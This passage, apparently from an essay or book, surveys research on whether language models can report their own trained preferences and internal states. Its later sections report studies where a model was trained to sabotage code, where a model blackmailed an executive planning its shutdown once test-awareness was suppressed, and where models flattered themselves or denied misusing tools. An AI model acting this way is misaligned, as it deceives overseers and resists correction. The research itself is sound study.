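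## Whether language models can describe the preferences training gave them

Unlike a planted hint, which affects one answer, a drive steers a system across many situations. Researchers can give a language model a new drive by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on examples of some behaviour. If the examples never describe the behaviour, the model is in much the same position as the courier robot, which lost points for shaking but received no description of what it was learning. Researchers can then ask the model about its preferences and compare its answers with its choices.

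### Models that call themselves risk-takers

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. No example labelled either option as risky. In new conversations that included none of the examples, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

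In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on other models, training only a minimal adapter in a single layer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and a layer is one of the successive stages in which a model processes text. Every answer about risk then matched the trained behaviour, as did 85% of the answers about code. In a third task, they trained a model to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first. When they asked the model about its aim, its answers fitted the word 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

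Nobody trained these models to describe themselves, so training that gives a model a drive can also give it some knowledge of that drive. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer a simple explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on risky or safe choices did little more than add one fixed pattern of numbers to its activations. In the version trained to play safe, the words this pattern favoured included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Training seems to push the model towards a concept it already has, and the concept then affects both its choices and what it writes about itself.

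A model might describe its preferences correctly without consulting them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that fine-tuning may cause the preference and, by a separate path, the accurate report. Betley and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility of "two different effects of the same training data". Suppose an engineer gives the courier robot a planner that avoids shaking and also types "I avoid shaking" into the robot's self-model. The robot would describe itself correctly, but it would keep giving the same description if the engineer later removed the aversion.

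Training sometimes gives a model a preference that it doesn't reliably report. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when its instructions contained a trigger. The model learned to do this almost perfectly but did badly at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues, however, had got better results with the same task.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for risk-taking inside four small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They added patterns to the models' activations and measured how this changed the models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires and how much risk they took in two gambling games, such as pumping up a balloon that may burst. Patterns built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in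 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. Patterns built from a model's own choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Combining a pattern of each kind could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations designed to do so.

These results seem to contradict the single shared pattern that Wang and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that Betley's training covered many kinds of risky choice, so a general leaning towards risk was the easiest thing for a model to learn. The models in the gambling study had no such training, and they may not have had a general leaning to report. When Kocielnik and colleagues applied a pattern built from one game to the other, it kept only 7% of its effect.

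### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested language models for privileged access. They trained a model to answer questions such as "If you received this prompt, what would the second character of your reply be?" or "Would you choose the option that brings in more money?" without writing out any reasoning. As Karvonen and colleagues did later, they then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behavior and compared the two on new kinds of prompts.

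Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's. Giving GPT-4o more data about Llama did not close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, the researchers also changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A fixed description learned during the first round of training would have continued to match the old behaviour better.

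Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the property in question. A reader commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary they posted online, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose the prompt asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and the model would reply "Honduras". To give the second letter of its reply, the model only needs to treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" It can answer "o" without thinking about itself, and its answer will still fit its own behaviour better than another model's answer would.

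Binder and colleagues replied that even this could teach a model something about itself, just as people learn about their values by imagining themselves in a moral dilemma. That seems right, but the model learns only what it would do, not why. A courier robot that imagined a trip across town would find itself turning away from a bridge, but it could still mistakenly attribute this to a concern for safety.

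The advantage also disappeared for the questions closest to asking about drives. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. When the reply would be long, such as a film review or a story, the models did no better than always guessing their most common answer. This is what one would expect if they simulate themselves, because they cannot write a whole story internally before answering.

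### Reporting preferences that nobody described

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe their preferences in much finer detail than "risk-seeking". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers assigned each attribute a random number between −100 and 100 for how much Macbeth wanted it, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the numbers.

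These preferences belong to roles the models play. They still count as drives in the sense used here, because they steer a model's choices whenever it plays that role.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the models' answers and the preferences revealed in their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. On the same questions, the models without fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result.

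The researchers then gave the models the correct numbers for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Accuracy also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

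Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since fine-tuning might have instilled accurate reports alongside the preferences. The experiment also does not test for privileged access, because anyone with the 50 choices could estimate Macbeth's preferences statistically, much as the researchers did from the models' choices.

### When a preference becomes reportable

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, took up the first of these doubts by looking inside models that had learned such preferences. They used open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who was buying a washing machine. The experiment went as follows:

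1. Each character has five hidden preference weights, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>5</sub>, one for each attribute. The researchers draw them at random and scale them so that the strongest is 100 or −100.
2. An option x has a value x<sub>i</sub> for each attribute, which can range from min<sub>i</sub> to max<sub>i</sub>. The character's utility for the option, meaning how much the character wants it, is

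   U(x) = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × (x<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>) / (max<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>)

3. The model trains on pairs of options, with the higher-scoring one as the correct choice.
4. The researchers give the model new pairs and work out from its choices which preference weights it is using.
5. In separate conversations, they ask the model to state the weights, and they average its answers.

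Suppose Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price. One machine is a quarter of the way up the range for noise and three quarters of the way up the range for price, so it scores −100 × 0.25 − 40 × 0.75 = −55. Another is three quarters of the way up for noise and a quarter of the way up for price, so it scores −100 × 0.75 − 40 × 0.25 = −85. If the machines are otherwise the same, Gregor buys the first one.

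The researchers measured how well the model had learned the preferences by comparing the weights revealed by its choices with the target weights. To measure how well it could describe those preferences, they compared the weights it reported with the weights revealed by its choices. After 1,000 steps of training, the choices correlated with the targets at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's descriptions had improved much more than its choices, although it was never trained to describe them.

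The earlier version was clearly steered by a drive that it could not report in this way. The later version shows that a model can come to describe a drive without being trained to do so. Both are the same model at nearby points in training, so general intelligence is unlikely to explain why only the later version could describe the drive.

The ability to describe preferences depended partly on model size. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights all learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to describe its choices. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In the one run where they let Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before reporting, the steep early drop in accuracy did not appear. The model may have worked out its preferences by writing out imagined choices, which would be closer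 to studying itself from outside than to introspection.

Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter one layer after another to find out what had changed between the two versions. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and switching off the adapter affected choices and reports five or six layers sooner in the later version than in the earlier one. The preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the model's processing. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if that preference is available before the stages that put things into words.

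They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and could not describe its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were at chance or worse. So the smaller model could describe its preferences if training stored them in its earlier layers. The courier robot could have a similar problem if its planner used the shaking estimate only after its speech system had chosen an explanation.

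Accuracy alone does not show that a report is grounded, so the researchers also checked whether the same parts of a model produced both its choices and its reports. They trained 32 pairs of small new adapters, with each adapter for a single character. One adapter in each pair ran on top of the earlier version of the model and the other on top of the later version. Both chose well, but only the adapter on the later version gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They then measured the similarity between these two sets of contributions, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

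As a further check, the researchers ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and ran the other task. In the accurate reporters, this restored a given share of the adapter's effect with 8 to 12 times fewer parts. This partly answers the worry about causal bypassing. If one stored preference influences both the choice and the report, the report is accurate at least partly because the preference is there.

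The evidence has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Scores for the two groups overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model is confabulating. An accurate reporter with a low score might be reaching the right answer by an ungrounded route. Within the earlier version of the model, characters whose choosing and reporting shared more parts reported more accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.2. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports were again associated with preferences in earlier layers, but there was no delay, because accuracy either rose with the choices or stayed low.

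### What models say about their ordinary behaviour

Five random numbers attached to a fictional character are an unusual kind of drive. Developers would rather know how often a model lies under pressure, or gives up a correct answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured tendencies like these in nine evaluations, which also covered demographic bias, cheating for points, breaking an airline's rules and blackmail. It tested nine models but counted them as twelve, because three were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

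Each evaluation covers a range of situations. One, for instance, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a different one, in each of a range of school and university subjects. The researchers ask the model to predict its rate in each situation, then correlate the predictions with the measured rates. They also ask the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has specific information about its own tendencies, its predictions should correlate better with the measured rates when the questions are about itself.

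| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model acting as an analyst, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
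| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the behaviour of the model that gave them at 0.27 and that of the other models at 0.25. Nisbett and Bellows found much the same pattern in people in their job-application study.

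Similarity between the models doesn't fully explain why they did poorly when asked about themselves. There was almost nothing individual to know about their academic knowledge, because Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But in the airline tests that share was up to about 97%, and the models still did poorly.

Models consistently gave more favorable answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact test questions. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on academic questions. In a test of misusing tools under pressure, models flatly denied the behavior when asked about any named model, but gave estimates that varied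 with the situation when asked about AI agents in general. Reluctance therefore explains part of the failure, but changing the question to avoid it drew out knowledge about AI systems in general rather than self-knowledge.

The models did know a little about themselves. After the researchers controlled for how other models behaved, self-predictions that used the exact test questions still correlated weakly with the models' behavior (0.12). Most of that correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users, and some of it could reflect a good reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

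Stronger models did not do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models on the four evaluations where both groups varied enough to test. The stronger models' unaided self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. But where stronger models predicted better, they also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

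### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their tendencies, developers could measure those tendencies and train the models on the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. Each became much better at predicting how readily it agrees with statements, but the training also changed how readily it agreed, so a model trained this way may end up describing the tendencies it had before the training.

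G(M) is the model produced by fine-tuning the original model on a record of M's behaviour. The record describes G(M) correctly only if G(M) behaves as M did, in which case M is a fixed point of the procedure. Developers might have to measure and retrain several times to reach a fixed point, if they reach one at all. Gemma 4 31B changed so little that it nearly reached one in a single round, while Llama 3.3 70B changed about five times as much. These models do not act to falsify predictions about themselves, as the contrarian robot in the diagonal argument does, so nothing rules out a fixed point in advance.

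A model that learned its rates for some kinds of question did not become much better at describing itself in general. Blandfort and Pawar then repeated Binder's kind of training, in which a model learns to predict features of its next reply. Llama 3.3's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its unaided self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models had similar results.

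They hypothesize that the result depends on whether the model's activations already contain the information. When a model is about to reply, its activations contain something about that reply, and training only has to connect this to the words that describe it. How often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations follows from its weights, but the model may never represent that frequency while answering any one question. If it doesn't, training can only teach it the figure as a fact, like the height of a mountain.

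The courier robot's planner estimates how much shaking to expect on the bridge ahead, but it doesn't compute how many bridges the robot avoids in a month. To find that out, the robot would have to count them, or simulate many trips and add up the results.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by searching a model's activations for its own long-run rates. If they found the rates, the failure would lie in putting them into words.

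### Why some preferences are easier to report

The preferences in Atkinson's experiment also apply across many situations, yet Qwen3-32B described them well. This may be partly because each preference is simple and tied to a name. The question names Gregor Samsa, lists the five attributes and shows two washing machines, so whatever the model has stored about Gregor is probably active as it answers. A tendency to lie under pressure may not be tied to a single name or stored in one place. It could result from many small influences that combine differently each time, in which case there would be no short list of numbers for the model to read.

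The models also had no existing theory of which washing machines Gregor prefers. But they had been trained on a lot of text about how AI assistants behave, and Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the models' self-descriptions draw on it. General knowledge may also have helped Plunkett's models with characters whose preferences they had not been trained on. Atkinson and colleagues found that most untrained Qwen3 models described their choices better than chance, and suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions.

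The two studies also measured different things. Atkinson's 0.83 shows that a model's reports were accurate, and the shared parts suggest that they were grounded, but neither result shows that the model knew more than an outsider who had seen its choices. Blandfort and Pawar tested for that advantage and found almost none. A model can therefore give a grounded report of a drive without knowing the drive better than a careful observer does.

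Blandfort and Pawar's result is stronger evidence that self-aware machines are likely to gain access to their drives in practice, because it concerns behaviour that developers did not create for the experiment. Atkinson's result makes it harder to argue that such access is impossible. It also suggests what access depends on, since two versions of one model made nearly the same choices but differed sharply in how well they could describe them. The models showed knowledge mostly of what their drives are. None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out where a preference came from, and some of Bozoukov's questions included the information that the model had been fine-tuned.

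Most of the positive results come from models that are now old or small, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are more recent, but considerably stronger models exist as of December 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *Fable and Mythos model welfare*, an online review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, the model is heavily sceptical of its own self-reports. This scepticism is reasonable, but it does not show how accurate the reports are. Mythos 5 could have picked it up by reading about experiments on other models, in which case it would reflect the model's general knowledge about AI systems.

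## Experiments that alter a model's internal states and ask what it notices

A model that correctly calls itself a risk-taker may be consulting its preference, or it may only be repeating a true description it learned in training. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by creating an internal state in the model during the experiment and asking what it notices. The model can't have memorised the answer in training, because the state did not exist then.

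### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey calls this method concept injection. For the word "bread", it works like this:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations just before it replies.
2. The researcher does the same for many other words and subtracts the average of those activations. What remains is a pattern of numbers that represents bread.
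3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that somebody may inject a "thought" into the model's activations, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. On some trials, the researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and replies. On the others, the researcher adds nothing.
5. A second model checks whether the answer reported an injected thought before mentioning bread, and whether it named the right word.

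Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. Suppose an engineer raises the courier robot's shaking estimate, and the robot says "I expect to be shaken." The first criterion, accuracy, requires that the estimate is in fact high. Grounding requires that the robot would have said something else if the estimate had been low. Internality rules out cases where the robot inferred the answer from seeing itself turn away from a bridge. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the robot to have registered somewhere that it expects shaking. The robot fails this criterion if the high estimate only makes it more likely to say "shaken", because it then recognises nothing about itself until it has spoken.

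Lindsey did not show directly that any model meets the last criterion, but the yes-or-no question gives some indirect evidence. Injecting a pattern that represents bread could easily make a model say "bread", but it is not obvious how it would make the model say that it detects a thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett, who warned about causal bypassing, consider this the strongest existing test for ruling it out.

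Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the injected word on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't make it more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey warns that other details in the answers, such as describing the thought as "overly intense", may be confabulated.

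These two models were the most capable ones in the experiment, so introspection may improve with intelligence, although among the other models performance was not closely related to capability. The models also needed to be told what to look for, and nobody can tell a machine to look for a drive that nobody suspects. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers under injection suggested introspective awareness.

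### Whether the model meant to say it

Lindsey also tested whether models consult their own earlier intentions. The model is asked to read a sentence and say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the researcher asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually answers that it was an accident. If the researcher injects the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 is more likely to accept the word as its own, and it makes up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern after the reply has no similar effect, so the model seems to check what it had been about to say.

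This comes closer than simple detection to knowing what caused a particular thought. In ordinary conversation, a record of what one was about to say would usually give the right answer, but here it gives the wrong one because the researcher supplied the word. The model's reason is a confabulation, much like the reasons people gave for photographs they had not chosen. A system can evidently have real access to one of its states and still make up an explanation of how it arose.

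The test worked best with injections slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts had no effect on this test. Lindsey concludes that the models rely on several mechanisms in different situations, so it is risky to assume that a model with one of these abilities can also inspect its drives.

### Noticing that something happened without knowing what

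Other researchers repeated the detection test with 821 words on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection but were bad at identifying the injected word. At some settings, more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". This probably reflects Qwen's general bias toward that word more than the injections, since Qwen also answers "apple" with a probability of about 97% when simply asked to name a word.

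Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average at one layer. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before but named far fewer of them, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. So the model may detect a disturbance first and identify the word only because the injection continues to influence it while it writes. The researchers compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people fill in a plausible cause when they cannot observe the real one.

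Some of the "yes" answers may also not reflect any detection of the injection. The researchers kept the rest of the set-up but asked an absurd question instead: whether a politician was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes up to 16% of the time. It reported a thought much more often when asked the real question, on 30% to 60% of trials, so it was probably detecting something, though perhaps less often than those figures suggest.

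### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection:

1. The injected pattern activates a great many features in the next few layers. Each responds to disturbances in a particular direction and provides a little evidence that something has changed.
2. These features suppress others in later layers, which the researchers call gates. The gates are active by default and make the model answer "no".
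3. Once the gates are quiet enough, the model can answer "yes".

To test whether the model's reports depend on the gates, the researchers injected words while holding the most important gates at their normal level of activity, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also set the gates to the level they would have had during an injection, without injecting anything, and the model falsely reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Because the reports depend on the gates, anything else that quiets them can also produce a false report. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the injected word, which fits the finding that models can notice an injection but wrongly guess that the word is "apple".

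Gemma did not have this ability before post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, it reported detecting a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each training stage. Reliable detection first appeared after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on the better replies alone did not produce it, and the topic of the pairs made little difference.

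This gives some support to defenders of introspective access, because nobody was trying to teach OLMo to detect injected thoughts. A limited kind of access can arise as a by-product of training for something else. But it came from one particular kind of training. Earlier versions of the model had already learned a great deal about the world and still could not distinguish an injection from no injection.

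Models may also have more access than they normally show. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single fixed pattern to add to the model's activations. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on words not used to train the pattern, with no false alarms.

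Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between the information in a model's internal states and what the model reports. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked whether the model had detected a thought, so any trace of the concept had to come from the model's stored record of that exchange. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

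They also looked at which answer each layer would favour if the processing stopped there. Several layers before the end, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but the last two or three layers reduced it sharply. The researchers don't know why, but it may be because post-training discourages claims of self-awareness. A model that denies noticing anything may still carry usable information about what happened, so its denial is weak evidence that it lacks access.

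The effect depends on wording in ways that nobody yet understands. Qwen did well when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and it did even better after several paragraphs of meaningless filler. The explanatory document helped Qwen but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen also performed about as well when its instructions falsely stated that the researchers had changed its weights, so it probably could not tell what they had done. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a trace of the injected concept may persist in a model that does not recognise it as a thought.

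### Tampering, or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detecting an injection is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. In the original experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could tell only that something was unusual would get a perfect score.

To test whether models could tell a concept injected into their activations from one planted in the text, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in writing that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely raised a false alarm on ordinary trials but often classified the written obsession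 as an injection. When the researchers added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish manipulated text from altered activations.

This mistake may be less serious than it sounds. Instructions to be obsessed with sushi presumably change a model's activations, perhaps in a way that resembles an injection. People can notice a craving without knowing whether an advertisement or hunger caused it, and Singh and colleagues distinguish knowing one's state from knowing where it came from. But the experiment does show that the models' answers are poor evidence about the source of a state. A machine drawn to something might not be able to tell whether its training, its instructions or an intruder was responsible.

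Singh and colleagues' deeper objection would apply even if a model passed the new test. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large could be extremely reliable, and its reports would depend on its internal state, but it would only be reacting to a number. They think introspection in a strong sense also requires what they call second-order computation, in which the system represents its state as a state of its own. They admit they have no direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest evidence that would help, such as a model using information about its state to express doubt or correct itself.

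Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model seemed to read its own activations. Ji-An's team sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a pattern in the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but it may not have needed to read its activations to do so. In one version, simple classifiers given only the words, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model. In another, Singh and colleagues used an activation pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

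### The temperature test

Researchers also dispute what counts as introspection when a model judges its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. A model cannot read this setting directly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They consider a correct answer a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They do not consider Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants to be introspection. In that account, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times.

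Song and colleagues think this standard is too low. They compare the model to a patient whose temperature someone takes overnight. The patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but nobody would call that introspection.

Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and to report whether their temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Neither group did better than chance.

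These results count against the elephant example even under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy. But Comșa and Shanahan offered the example to clarify a concept, not to measure an ability. Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude the example anyway, because the model gets its answer from its own output.

Concept injection does better by Song's standard, because an outsider who sees only the conversation before the model answers cannot know that an injection took place. An engineer who could see the activations might well detect injections more reliably than a model that misses four out of five, but Song and colleagues compare the model only with outsiders who have no special knowledge of the situation. So the detection experiments provide some evidence of privileged access, even if Singh and colleagues are right that this is not enough for introspection in the strong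 sense.

### Changing a state that nobody has named

The original claim is that a machine could change its drives as well as know them. Neurofeedback experiments test a small part of that ability. In the human version, a person watches a circle on a screen and tries to make it bigger. The circle's size depends on the person's brain activity. Nobody tells them how the two are related, but with practice people can learn to control the size.

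Aoki and colleagues adapted this for language models in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and maximise a score. A classifier calculated the score from the model's activations, for instance from how positive a sentiment they represented. Some sessions rewarded positive sentiment and others negative. Because the sentence never changed and the model wasn't told the scoring rule, it could raise its score only by changing its activations. In Ji-An's earlier experiment on control, a model could succeed just by writing a kinder sentence.

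Aoki and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. Results differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of them, but every effect was small, and these results clustered in one dataset and one model. In the sentiment sessions they plotted, activations drifted towards the positive under all types of feedback, including random scores.

Models are much better at changing an internal state when somebody names it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found that they represented aquariums more strongly than when they were told not to think about them. The models in the neurofeedback study were different and mostly less capable, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a model can strengthen a state somebody describes to it long before it can find one by trial and error. Nobody had described the courier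 robot's aversion to shaking, so the robot would have to find the aversion before it could deliberately change it.

### Which contents a model can report

If a model can report some of its internal contents, it matters a great deal whether its drives are among them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the most detailed attempt so far to separate what Claude can report from what it can't. The researchers drew on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised brain systems work unconsciously and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention that Anthropic was still revising its report, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers.

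For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. They call these patterns together the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts fit into it at once, and more than nine tenths of Claude's internal activity takes place outside it. When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared in the J-space before Claude answered. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

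Claude also uses the J-space to reason. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, Claude first has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

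One experiment shows that a model's report can fail to match its behaviour. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude wrote in fluent Spanish. For this well-practised task, it evidently used information about the language that it did not use in its report.

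This suggests that a model is most likely to be able to report drives that take part in deliberate planning, since these should often appear in the J-space, as Minsky's argument about planners implies. A drive that works through practised, automatic behaviour might never appear there, even if it strongly influenced what the model did.

Some drives do appear in a model's J-space. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where its output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model's J-space contained no such words. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything,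 and it did not attempt blackmail. After the researchers suppressed the patterns related to being in a test, it sometimes did. Its suspicion that it was being tested was apparently one cause of its good behaviour, and one it could in principle report.

In both cases, though, the researchers read the words with their own instrument. The words could have influenced a report, but either model might still have given a dishonest one. It is also unclear what role a word in the J-space plays. "Blackmail" and "leverage" appeared as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, and they might have reflected a temptation or just an accurate understanding of the situation. Because each pattern belongs to a single word, the method may also miss a motive that takes a whole sentence to express.

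### Teaching models to describe their own workings

Developers can try to train introspective access rather than wait for it to emerge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe their internal features and the causal structure of their processing. Singh and colleagues say the models explained their own workings better than other models could. They attribute this to how the models are built, since a model already works with its own activations, while another model must first learn to translate them. They therefore do not regard the advantage as introspection in the psychological sense.

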